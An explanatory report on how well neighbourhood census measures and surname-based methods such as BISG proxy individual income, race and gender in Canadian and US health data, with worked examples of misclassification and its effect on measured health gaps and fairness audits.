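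If a patient moves and does not tell the health plan, the analyst will look up the old neighbourhood. Postal codes can also move, because Canada Post sometimes retires a code and later reuses it elsewhere, usually close by. But in the late 1990s, all codes starting with V1H moved about 400 km south within British Columbia. Wilkins and Peters supply a separate program for older records with these codes, and an analyst who skips it may place patients in the wrong part of the province.

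**Post-office boxes** show where people collect their mail, which may not be where they live. Where possible, PCCF+ uses census data on where box holders live. Otherwise, it may estimate the area from the first three characters of the postal code. When Wilkins and Peters tested that method on its own, the errors in area populations came to 41.8%. US researchers have the same problem. In *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults*, a study of people with or at risk of knee arthritis, 44 participants gave a post-office box. The researchers could assign a county-level SVI score to 465 people, but a census-tract score to only 422.

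**People without a fixed address** may have no neighbourhood to look up. A clerk might enter the postal code of a shelter, a relative or the hospital itself, and the patient would then get that place's income quintile. If the clerk leaves the field blank, the patient may be left out of the analysis. A made-up code can be worse. Wilkins and Peters warn against using H0H0H0, Santa Claus's postal code, because PCCF+ would place every patient with that code in Montreal.

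Neighbourhood measures also have gaps for **people in institutions**. A dissemination area made up entirely of institutions, such as nursing homes, has no neighbourhood income. The Canadian Index of Multiple Deprivation relies on the long-form census, which leaves out people in institutions, so Statistics Canada cautions that the index reflects a healthier population than average. This matters for algorithms that predict who will need long-term care, because some of the patients already live in long-term care homes.

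### Suppressed and rounded counts

Statistics Canada protects people's privacy by withholding some figures for small areas and rounding others. According to *Reference materials, 2021 Census*, it also withholds data of unacceptable quality. For the version of PCCF+ that used the 2006 census, the agency filled gaps in area income with estimates from adjacent areas. A patient in a small, poor area could therefore have received an income label based on richer areas nearby.

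Rounding matters most for small groups. Statistics Canada usually rounds published counts up or down to a multiple of five, so a group of 12 people might appear as 10 or 15. In an area of 400 residents, the group's share would be 2.5% or 3.8% instead of 3%. Rounding up adds only three people to the count, but that is a quarter of the group. Statistics Canada says it avoids this problem in its own deprivation index by using census data from before any rounding or suppression. Analysts who build an index from published tables cannot do this.

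### When Statistics Canada recommends area measures

In March 2026, Statistics Canada published recommendations on when researchers should use area measures, based on a review of 25 years of studies from Canada, the United States and Europe. Findings varied on how well area measures match personal ones. Statistics Canada concluded that relying only on neighbourhood socioeconomic status as a proxy for personal status is generally "not advisable", though measures for small areas, such as dissemination areas, match personal status more closely than those for large areas.

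The recommendations depend on the research question and the population:

| Situation | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about differences between individuals, and there are enough personal data | Personal data | Strong |
| The question is about surroundings, such as access to health care or open space | Area index | Strong |
| City neighbourhoods where residents are similar | Single figure or index | Strong |
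| City neighbourhoods where residents differ | Index, if personal data are not available | Some |
| Rural populations | Personal data or a single figure | Some |
| Small groups whom surveys or records cover poorly | Single figure or index | Some |

The agency recommends combining individual and area data in one model to answer questions about both people and their surroundings. It found little evidence on using area measures to target public health programmes, and not enough to make any recommendation for rare health outcomes or international comparisons.

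An audit of whether an algorithm treats low-income patients fairly compares individuals, so the analyst should use personal data. An area measure is the right tool for testing whether the algorithm works equally well in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

The advice on small groups needs more care. Statistics Canada gives racialized and Indigenous people as examples of such groups. An area measure can show that health is worse where more members of a group live, but it is much less useful for deciding who belongs to the group.

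## How often neighbourhood income is wrong about the person

Even if an analyst found the right dissemination area for every patient and used current census figures, most patients would be placed in the wrong income quintile. Researchers have compared neighbourhood income with tax records, census returns or survey answers for the same people. In three Canadian comparisons, only 27% to 29% of people fell in the same quintile on both measures. Assigning quintiles at random would have produced a match for 20%.

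### Income differences among neighbours

The variation in people's incomes has two parts:

total variation = variation between neighbourhoods + variation within neighbourhoods

A neighbourhood income figure can reflect differences between neighbourhoods, but not differences between the people within one. It gives a retired widow on a small pension the same income as the two working lawyers next door, however accurate the census is. The figure would be accurate for everyone only if neighbours all had similar incomes.

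Most of the variation in household income seems to lie within neighbourhoods, so neighbourhood income misses it. Hanley and Morgan (2008), in *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income*, compared area income with tax data on households in British Columbia and found a correlation of 0.32 between the two rankings. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the rankings have in common, about 10%. This is only a rough guide, since it uses income ranks rather than dollars.

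Household incomes in rich and poor neighbourhoods overlap. Davis, Mahar and Strumpf (2023), in *Agreement between individual and neighborhood income measures in patients with colorectal cancer*, studied 103,530 Canadians who had filled in a long-form census before their diagnosis. After adjustment for household size, median household income was $30,451 in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and $54,882 in the richest fifth. But a quarter of the patients in the richest fifth had incomes below $33,608, close to the median in the poorest fifth.

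Area averages also hide very high and very low incomes. Marra, Lynd and colleagues (2011), in *Agreement between aggregate and individual-level measures of income and education*, surveyed three groups of patients in British Columbia and sorted both their own incomes and their areas' median incomes into three bands. Of those with rheumatoid arthritis, about 20% reported a household income under $20,000, but only 3% lived in a dissemination area with a median that low. The area median put none of the low-income arthritis patients in the right band. Quintiles avoid part of this problem, because some areas always count as the poorest fifth, but people in the same area still have different incomes.

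### An example with 10,000 people

In an illustrative population of 10,000 people, 2,000 have low incomes and 2,000 live in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, but only 700 are in both groups.

| | Poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Not low income | 1,300 | 6,700 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

An analyst who labels everyone in the poorest fifth as low-income gets these results:

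- Sensitivity is 700 of 2,000, or 35%.
- Positive predictive value is also 700 of 2,000, or 35%.
- Specificity is 6,700 of 8,000, or 83.75%.
- Negative predictive value is also 6,700 of 8,000, or 83.75%.

The proxy group is the same size as the real low-income group, so the proxy wrongly includes as many people as it misses, 1,300 in each case. The analyst would therefore report the correct number of low-income people, even though 65% of the people labelled low-income do not have low incomes.

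Labelling a random fifth of the population as low-income would give a specificity of 80% and a sensitivity of 20%. The neighbourhood label does better, with a specificity of 83.75%, but it misses nearly two-thirds of people with low incomes because they live outside the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods.

Real data give results similar to the example. Among the colorectal cancer patients, living in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, as a marker of being in the lowest household income quintile, had a sensitivity of 32%, a specificity of 83%, a positive predictive value of 36% and a negative predictive value of 81%.

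### Agreement beyond chance

Many of these studies report **kappa**, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, the proxy is right about 700 people with low incomes and 6,700 people without, so observed agreement is 74%. If people with low incomes were spread evenly across all neighbourhoods, 400 of them would live in the poorest fifth and 6,400 people without low incomes would live elsewhere, so agreement by chance would be 68%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.19.

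Kappa treats a patient who is one quintile off the same as a patient who is four off. **Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for smaller errors. One common version gives 75% credit for an error of one quintile, 50% for two and 25% for three. Another penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. The colorectal data produce a weighted kappa of 0.18 with the first version and about 0.26 with the second, so small differences between studies may not mean much.

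### Canadian comparisons

Hanley and Morgan had unusually good income data because British Columbia's public drug plan bases its coverage on household income, which the province gets from the federal tax agency. They had incomes for 1.36 million households, or 78% of those they could link to an area. They divided the households into ten equal groups by household income, and again by neighbourhood income. Only 14.9% of households were in the same group both times, compared with the 10% expected by chance (kappa 0.055), and 37% were in the same or an adjacent group, compared with 28% by chance.

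Households that had not joined the drug plan were more common in richer areas, which could have affected the result. The researchers therefore assumed, as a best case, that area income was exactly right for every missing household. Even then, only a third of all households had incomes that matched their area's.

A 2020 Ontario study compared neighbourhood income with self-reported income for people who answered the Canadian Community Health Survey between 2005 and 2012. Kappa was 0.11, and 29% of respondents were in the same income quintile on both measures. Some of the disagreement could come from respondents reporting their incomes incorrectly, or from differences in how the survey and the census define income.

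Davis and colleagues removed much of that second problem by taking both measures from the census, adjusting both for household size in the same way, and ranking both within each city. Agreement was still poor, with a weighted kappa of 0.18.

According to the study's abstract, 17% of patients were in the same quintile on both measures. This appears to be a mistake, since it would mean that neighbourhood income did worse than random labels. In the detailed counts, 27,850 of the 103,530 patients (27%) were in the same quintile, and those counts also give the published weighted kappa. Another 35% were one quintile off.

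The counts show where patients in each household income group lived:

| Household income | Poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quintile | 32% | 23% | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Middle quintile | 18% | 22% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| Highest quintile | 10% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 34% |

Neighbourhood income gives some information about patients at the top and bottom of the income range, but almost none about those in the middle, who were spread nearly evenly across all five income groups.

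### American and British comparisons

*Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures* (2021) used survey data on about 3.5 million Americans and split both household and area income at the national median. With two groups, a random guess would be right half the time. Of people with household incomes above the median, 63% lived in census tracts above the median. Of the rest, 60% lived in tracts at or below the median. For counties, which are much larger, the figures were 57% and 58%.

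Smaller areas help only a little. Marra and colleagues found no significant difference overall between census tracts and the smaller dissemination areas in how often patients were assigned to the right income band, although their samples were small.

British results are similar. Ingleby, Belot and colleagues tested area measures on 9,547 cancer patients in England and Wales in *Assessment of the concordance between individual-level and area-level measures* (2020). Their area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen deprived person lives in a more deprived area than a randomly chosen person who is not deprived. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure would give 1. Area income deprivation predicted a patient's own income with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.59. Area measures did slightly better for education and occupation, at 0.62 to 0.65.

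*Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* (Bensken, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) compared area deprivation with problems that patients reported themselves, such as a lack of food, stable housing or transport. The data covered 1,330,201 adults at community health centres in 22 US states, but the centres had asked only 244,155 of them about these problems. A quarter of those asked reported at least one.

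The researchers used 70% of the patients who had answered to find the best cut-off on each of three deprivation indices, and the other 30% to test the cut-offs. The indices had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.49, so they were no better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 68%, but assuming that no patient had any of these problems would have been right about 75% of the time. Choosing a different one of the three indices would not have helped, because they were all highly correlated.

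These results are weaker evidence about income than the Canadian ones, because income doesn't fully determine whether a person has transport or secure housing. More than half of the patients were at or below the federal poverty level, so there was less variation for an index to detect. The centres also asked different questions in different ways. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the health system they attended accounted for 38% of the variation in who reported a problem, so some of the mismatch may come from how the centres asked.

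### Who gets the wrong label

A proxy can have the same overall error rate in two studies but misclassify different people. The clearest evidence on race comes from Makkad and colleagues, who tested a census-tract deprivation index on nearly 1.26 million Ohio births from 2012 to 2021. They had no data on family income, so they counted a child as disadvantaged if the parent who gave birth had less than 12 years of education. A child was disadvantaged under the proxy if the family's tract scored at least 0.43, the cutoff for the most deprived quarter of tracts after weighting by the number of children.

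| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Black children | 81.1% | 40.4% |
| White children | 53.7% | 81.0% |
| All children | 61.2% | 74.1% |

Among children whose parent had finished high school, the index wrongly labelled about 60% of Black children and 19% of White children as disadvantaged. Among children whose parent had not finished, it failed to label 19% of Black children and 46% of White children as disadvantaged.

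The difference comes from where families live. Black children whose parent had more than a high school education lived in tracts with a median score of 0.44, the same as for White children whose parent had not finished high school. Because 0.44 is just above the cut-off, more than half of these Black children counted as disadvantaged.

A higher cut-off would have kept some of these children from being labelled disadvantaged, but it would also have missed more of those who really were. The index also seems to be less informative about Black children overall. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 121.5% for Black children and 134.7% for White children, compared with 100% for random labelling.

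Data about the person can have the same problem. Makkad and colleagues also tried treating any child without private health insurance as disadvantaged. Specificity was only 27% for Black children, compared with 67% for White children. However, parents' education is an imperfect standard for judging these labels. Some parents who finished high school are poor, so some labels counted as errors may be right about the family's income.

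Rural residents are also more likely to get the wrong label. In the colorectal study, 24% of rural patients were in the same quintile on both measures, compared with 28% of urban patients, and the weighted kappa was 0.11 for rural patients and 0.20 for urban ones. Rural areas often cover a large territory with a mix of households, and the random allocation of some rural postal codes adds more error.

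In British Columbia, neighbourhood income matched household income slightly better for households with someone aged 65 or over (rank correlation 0.38) than for other households (0.32).

Neighbourhood income can hide that people with low incomes are often older. In the colorectal study, the average age was 68 in the lowest household income quintile and 61 in the highest, but 65 in the poorest neighbourhoods and 64 in the richest. Similarly, women made up 54% of patients in the lowest household income quintile but only 46% in the poorest neighbourhoods. An analyst who relied on neighbourhood income would therefore describe low-income patients as younger and more often male than they are.

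Marra and colleagues point out that a person's current income may be a poor guide to what they earned before they retired or became too ill to work. A retired engineer with a modest pension may own a house in an expensive neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood's income might reflect the engineer's lifetime resources better than last year's tax return. Hanley and Morgan make a similar point about incomes that rise and fall from year to year. Some of the mismatch between neighbourhood and individual income in these studies may therefore come from the limits of annual income as a measure, although none of the studies had the data to tell how much.

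### Why health gaps usually shrink

When a proxy puts people in the wrong groups, the groups become more alike, and the health gap between them usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose 20% of people with low incomes in the population of 10,000 go into hospital each year, compared with 10% of everyone else, so the true gap is 10 percentage points.

The poorest fifth of neighbourhoods contains 700 people with low incomes, of whom 140 go into hospital, and 1,300 others, of whom 130 do. The admission rate there is 270 in 2,000, or 13.5%. The same calculation for the other neighbourhoods gives 930 in 8,000, or 11.6%. The gap between neighbourhoods is only 1.9 points. In general,

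observed gap = true gap × (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1)

With the values in the example, the observed gap is 10 × (0.35 + 0.8375 − 1), or about 1.9 points. The formula assumes that people with the same income have the same risk wherever they live. If people in poor neighbourhoods are sicker than others with the same income, the observed gap will be larger. The same dilution can shrink the gaps measured in a fairness audit.

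In the colorectal study, 71% of patients in the lowest quintile of household income died during follow-up, compared with 51% in the highest, a gap of 20 points. When patients were grouped by neighbourhood income instead, the figures were 66% and 57%, a gap of 9 points.

If neighbourhood income had mattered only as an imperfect guide to household income quintile, the gap would have been even smaller, at about 6 points. This estimate applies the death rate for each household quintile to the mix of patients in each neighbourhood group. The other 3 points must come from something else that differs between rich and poor neighbourhoods, possibly income differences within a household quintile, savings, or the neighbourhood itself.

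Using neighbourhood income in place of household income can also hide differences between income groups. In British Columbia, average spending on prescription drugs was $743 in the lowest household income decile, $534 in the fifth and $912 in the highest. When Hanley and Morgan grouped the same population by neighbourhood income, the averages stayed between $653 and $785. An analyst with only the neighbourhood figures would have missed the dip in the middle and most of the rise at the top.

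### Why some studies find larger gaps

Geronimus and colleagues (1996) linked two US surveys to census data and found that area measures tended to exaggerate the effect of personal circumstances on health. In the 2021 comparison of 3.5 million Americans, by contrast, area measures consistently understated the relationship between socioeconomic status and death, though tract measures came closer than county measures to the results for individuals.

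These results can conflict because researchers express the gap in different ways. Some compare groups, such as the poorest and richest quintiles. Others estimate how much health changes with each additional $10,000 of income. The colorectal data show that the choice can reverse the result:

| | By household income | By neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in deaths, lowest and highest quintiles | 20 points | 9 points |
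| Difference in median household income | About $76,000 | About $24,000 |
| Difference in deaths per $10,000 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

From the same patients, an analyst would conclude that neighbourhood income understates the gap by more than half when comparing quintiles, but overstates it when calculating the difference per $10,000.

The estimate by quintile shrinks because rich and poor neighbourhoods both contain a mix of incomes, so their typical households are not very different. The estimate per $10,000 divides by this smaller income difference, which undoes much of the shrinkage. The result can even be too large, because richer neighbourhoods also tend to have more educated residents, better services and cleaner air, and the calculation counts their effects as effects of income.

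These death rates do not account for age, and patients with low household incomes were older. But the pattern remains after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. The risk of death at any given time was 36% higher in the lowest household income quintile than in the highest, and 20% higher in the poorest neighbourhoods than in the richest. The difference in risk is larger for household income, but the income gap between those quintiles is also about three times as large as the gap between the neighbourhoods.

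### When poor labels give similar results

Some researchers argue that neighbourhood income reveals the same health inequalities as personal income, even if it is often wrong about individuals. Their best evidence comes from six rounds of the Canadian Community Health Survey between 2003 and 2013. Agreement between the two measures was low (weighted kappa 0.19 to 0.21), but they showed generally comparable inequalities in diabetes, smoking and obesity. The researchers concluded that either measure could be used to monitor health inequalities in Canada, though they recommended looking at both where possible.

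Neighbourhood income is a reasonable measure for tracking whether a health gap is growing or shrinking across a country. A health agency can find out whether diabetes is more common in poor areas without knowing which residents are poor.

Finding similar gaps by neighbourhood income and personal income is a weaker defence of the labels themselves. Wrong labels reduce the gap, other differences between neighbourhoods add to it, and the two effects may cancel out for one disease but not for another. The Ontario researchers used some of the same survey data to study deaths before old age, and found larger gaps by personal income than by neighbourhood income. Within each group of neighbourhoods, people with lower incomes were still more likely to die early, which an analyst with only neighbourhood data could not have seen.

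### Correcting the estimate

An analyst who knows how often a proxy is wrong can sometimes correct an estimate of a health gap without finding out each person's income. Davis, Banack and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, tried this with data on 21,560 people with colorectal cancer, some of the same patients as in the 2023 study.

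They first calculated how often patients in each neighbourhood income quintile belonged to each household income quintile. Of the patients in the poorest neighbourhoods, for example, 34% were in the lowest household quintile and 27% in the second lowest. They then used these probabilities to give every patient a new quintile at random, and calculated the gap in deaths. They repeated this 10,000 times to allow for the uncertainty.

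Patients in the lowest quintile of neighbourhood income were 1.18 times as likely to die within five years as those in the highest. The correction raised this ratio to 1.42, close to the 1.46 that the researchers found with actual household incomes.

The match is close partly because Davis and colleagues took the probabilities from the same patients whose results they were correcting. An analyst without household incomes would have to use probabilities from another study, which might not fit the analyst's own patients. The researchers also calculated separate probabilities for patients who died and patients who survived, so their figures suit only studies of five-year deaths in similar populations. They had to leave out people without postal codes, who were more likely to have low household incomes.

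The correction also works only for groups. It randomly assigns each patient an income quintile, weighted by how common each quintile is in that type of neighbourhood, so the retired widow and the lawyers next door may swap quintiles between repetitions. The average gap can be nearly right, but the analyst still does not know which of them has the low income.

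## Race and gender inferred from where a person lives

Analysts also use neighbourhood census figures to guess a person's race. How well this works depends mainly on segregation, because an address is a much better clue to a resident's race when most members of a group live in a few neighbourhoods than when they live all over the city. Adding the person's surname helps, at least in the United States. The method hardly works for gender, because almost every neighbourhood has about as many women as men.

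### Labels and probabilities

One method labels everyone who lives where a group makes up a large share of residents. *Geozones* (Peters, Oliver and Carrière, 2012) describes a version for Canadian health records. The analyst calculates the group's share of the population in each dissemination area, ranks the areas by that share, and divides them into classes, usually five, that each contain the same number of group members. Because members are concentrated in some areas, the top class contains far fewer areas than the bottom one.

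Peters and colleagues designed the method to compare areas. It becomes a proxy for race when an analyst treats everyone in the top class as a member of the group.

The other method treats each group's share of an area's population as a probability. If 30% of an area's residents are Black, each resident whose race is unknown gets a 30% chance of being Black. *Alzheimer Dementia Among Individuals With Down Syndrome*, a study of people with US public insurance, used a version of this for the roughly 16% of people whose race or ethnicity was missing. A statistical model filled in each missing entry 30 times, using the racial make-up of the person's ZIP code along with age, sex and type of coverage. The 30 versions differ most for the people whose race is hardest to guess, so the results reflect that uncertainty.

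### The effect of segregation

In a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 belong to a certain group. An analyst labels as members all 20,000 people who live in the fifth of neighbourhoods where the group's share is highest. The table shows the results for a fairly mixed city and a more segregated one.

| | Mixed city | Segregated city |
|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the labelled neighbourhoods | 25% | 45% |
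| Group members labelled | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Other people labelled | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 45% |

Segregation makes the label much better at finding group members, but even in the segregated city more than half of the people labelled are not members. The positive predictive value cannot exceed 50%, because the analyst labelled 20,000 people and the group has only 10,000 members. For a group of 1,000, the limit would be 5%. The analyst could label fewer neighbourhoods, but would miss more members.

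Using probabilities instead of a label gives the correct size for the group. In the mixed city, people in the top fifth of neighbourhoods would each have a 25% chance of belonging to the group and everyone else a 6.25% chance, which adds up to 10,000 people, whereas the label would give 20,000. But the analyst would still know little about any one resident, since nobody's probability is above 25%.

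### Indigenous people in cities

Peters and colleagues used the 2006 census to show how much residential concentration varies between Indigenous groups, and between cities and the rest of the country. The table gives the share of each group living in dissemination areas where their own group made up at most 10% of residents, or more than 90%.

| | In and around cities: at most 10% | In and around cities: over 90% | Elsewhere: at most 10% | Elsewhere: over 90% |
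|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Indigenous people | 52% | 8% | 10% | 60% |
| First Nations | 57% | 13% | 9% | 70% |
| Métis | 74% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Inuit | 94% | 0% | 4% | 59% |

Labelling everyone in majority-Indigenous areas as Indigenous would correctly identify about 71% of Indigenous people living outside the influence of cities, but only about 13% of those in and around cities. Labelling everyone in majority-Métis areas as Métis would identify almost none of the Métis people in and around cities.

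The people the label identifies may also differ from those it misses. Peters and colleagues warn that findings from areas with a high share of Indigenous residents do not necessarily apply to Indigenous people elsewhere. A First Nations person in a remote community may live hours from a hospital, while a First Nations person in Winnipeg may live near one. If an algorithm worked well for the first but badly for the second, an audit based on this label would probably miss the problem.

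Peters and colleagues note that a national cut-off for classifying neighbourhoods as immigrant areas would leave out much of Atlantic Canada, although immigrants do cluster in some areas there. Analysts can set local cut-offs instead, but the results are then no longer comparable across the country.

### What broad categories hide

Analysts can get around small numbers by combining groups, but this hides the differences between them. Suppose 30% of a neighbourhood's residents are Chinese, 7% are South Asian and 3% are Black. An analyst who knows only that 40% are racialized would treat the neighbourhood the same as one where the entire 40% is Black. If an algorithm overestimated risk for one of these groups and underestimated it for another, the errors could cancel out and make the algorithm look fair to racialized patients as a whole.

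A broad category can also hide a higher-risk group among white patients. According to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records concealed a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. Comparing white patients with racialized patients would also conceal this risk, because White Gypsy/Travellers would count as white.

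Many people also belong to more than one racial or ethnic category. *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* reports that 44% of 847 people surveyed at a Honolulu hospital listed more than one race or ethnicity, and those who did listed an average of 3.1. A proxy that assigns each person to one category would drop most of these people's answers.

### Adding a surname

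**Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding** (BISG) combines a person's surname with their address. US researchers introduced it in 2008, and it is now common in studies of health care and lending. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to each racial group, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. The second is the share of each racial group's members who live in the person's area. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two terms for each group and scales the results to add up to 100%.

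The following example uses invented figures for a patient named Lee. The area column shows how many of every 10,000 members of each group live in Lee's area.

| | P(race given surname) | P(area given race), per 10,000 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Black | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Asian | 40% | 10 | 4.0 | 80% |

Based on the surname alone, White and Asian are equally likely, but adding the area makes Asian five times as likely as White. If the patient lived in an area home to 2 in every 10,000 White people, 20 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 Asian people, the probabilities would be 15% White, 77% Black and 8% Asian.

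The second term is easy to confuse with the area's racial make-up. The surname figures already reflect how common each group is in the country, so multiplying them by each group's share of the area would count group size twice and bias the estimates towards large groups.

The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The "Asian" category, for example, includes people of Chinese and Indian descent, who have different surnames and often live in different neighbourhoods. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names and makes the same assumption about them.

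### Accuracy by group

Branham, Finegold and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, used names and addresses to estimate the race of people who bought health insurance through HealthCare.gov from 2015 to 2021. The C statistic, also called the AUC, was above 0.90 for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. It was only 0.62 for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 0.67 for multiracial people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

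Other health studies report similar figures for the four larger groups. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, for example, cites C statistics of 0.93 to 0.95. These are far better than the results for neighbourhood income, but surnames account for much of the difference. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* tested several models on the records of children with staph infections in Atlanta. The models used personal characteristics and census-tract figures, but not names. The best model was right about race 84% of the time, although its only options were Black, White and "Other". The models did worst on "Other" and on Hispanic ethnicity.

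A high C statistic does not guarantee that a person's most likely race is the right one. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared the race BIFSG gave as most likely with the self-reported race of more than 38 million registered voters in six southern US states. The data are recent, but they are not health records. The table shows the method's sensitivity for each group, meaning the share of that group it classified correctly.

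| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The figures are lower among Hispanic and Asian women partly because many women take their husband's surname. If an Asian woman takes the surname of a White husband named Miller, her surname suggests his race. Dasanaike tested this explanation in North Carolina, where old voter files contain women's earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, the method correctly identified the race of 11% using the current surname and 51% using the earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 14% and 40%.

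In the data, 13% of Asian women had the surname of a partner of another race. Leaving them out roughly halved the accuracy gap between Asian women and Asian men, so other causes must explain the rest. A health analyst who used the method to compare Asian women with Asian men would miss more of the women, particularly those who had married someone of another race.

These estimates can also be less reliable for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets whose race labels came from several methods, including estimates of this kind. The labels were wrong for more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. Researchers often leave such groups out. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* dropped American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial patients because there were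 too few of them, and *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* withheld results for the same groups because the estimates were less reliable. Both decisions are reasonable, but they leave the people for whom the method works worst without results.

### Probabilities instead of a single race

The study of workers' compensation states that BISG is "not designed to assign race/ethnicity to individual records". Its researchers estimated the size of each racial or ethnic group by adding up the probabilities across all claimants. Researchers in the medical debt study instead assigned each borrower their most likely race.

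Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, compared the two approaches using Florida's voter file. Giving each voter the most likely race made the White share of the electorate 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities produced smaller errors, with the White share 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low.

Labelling each person with their most likely race tends to overcount the largest group. If 100 voters each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, we would expect about 40 to be Black, but this method labels all 100 White. Using the probabilities themselves avoids this problem, though the resulting estimates of health gaps can still be wrong.

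### Estimates outside the United States

BISG depends on a table of surnames by race, which few countries other than the United States have. Chasalow and colleagues propose a method that replaces this table with a list of typical surnames for each group, which a large language model can write. The method estimates the probabilities for each group by comparing where similar names are common with where each group lives. In tests on US voters, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect, it was about as accurate as methods that use full name tables. It could make surname estimates possible in Canada, but analysts would still need patients' names, which data holders often remove before releasing health records.

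Some Canadian analysts have used American tools instead. In *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) built a system that finds the pathology reports British Columbia's cancer registry needs to record. The registry does not record ethnicity, so they estimated it from patients' names, using a program whose data came from the US census, Florida voter records and Wikipedia. The system performed almost equally well for White and non-White patients, identifying 98% of the reports the registry needed in both groups.

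This is weak evidence of fairness. The program could estimate ethnicity for only 11,576 of the 30,400 test reports, and patients with names it did not recognise may differ from the rest. Gondara and colleagues also combined all non-White patients, 11% of the total, into one group because most of the groups were too small to test separately. They acknowledge the program's many limitations and present the check as a starting point.

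### Whether to estimate race at all

Some people object to these methods even when they are accurate. Race in health data is supposed to be the patient's own description, and these methods replace it with a guess based on stereotypes about names and neighbourhoods. Some patients have refused to state their race, and an analyst who estimates it anyway overrides that choice. If the estimate ends up in the patient's record, a clinician might later mistake it for the patient's own answer.

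The objection is stronger for Indigenous people. Stirling and colleagues point out that the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) give Indigenous peoples specific rights over how others govern and use their data. An analyst who guesses Indigenous identity from addresses could produce statistics about a community without consulting its members.

The main defence of estimating race is that some disparities would otherwise stay hidden. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask car loan applicants about their race, so a federal regulator used BISG in the analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over harm to minority borrowers (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). In health care, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* studied members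 of a large Massachusetts insurer. Only 19% of them had reported their race, so using only those members would have left out the other 81%.

Leaving out people with missing data can also bias the results. In Branham and colleagues' data, race was missing for 31.5% of the insurance plans that people chose. Adding the estimates nearly doubled the Black and Hispanic shares of enrolment in 2021, while the White share rose by about two-fifths. This suggests that people who had not answered were disproportionately Black or Hispanic, and that the reported data alone made the programme look less diverse than it was. But the calculation assumes that people who do not answer resemble those with similar names and addresses who do.

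Most of the objections are to labelling individuals, while most of the benefits come from statistics about groups, so the two sides are closer than they seem. An analyst can calculate probabilities for a single study, report only group totals and keep the estimates out of patients' records. These precautions do not settle whether it is right to estimate the race of people who declined to give it. *IDEAL*, a project to improve race and ethnicity data in New York, takes the middle position that estimates cannot replace asking people but can help show which groups existing records cover badly.

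### Why neighbourhoods do not predict gender

Neighbourhood figures work as a proxy for race only because people of different races often live in different places, whereas men and women mostly live in the same neighbourhoods. In the 2021 census, 48.9% of Canadians aged 15 and over were men, 50.9% were women and 0.14% were non-binary, according to Statistics Canada's *Distribution of the population aged 15 and older, in private households*. Even in a neighbourhood where 55% of residents are women, labelling everyone a woman would be wrong for 45% of them.

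Transgender and non-binary people are few as well as dispersed. Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (2022) reported 100,815 transgender and non-binary people among nearly 30.5 million people aged 15 and over, or about 1 in 300. The share was 0.79% among people born from 1997 to 2006 and 0.12% among those born in 1945 or earlier. Older people may be less comfortable reporting their gender identity, so the true number may be higher.

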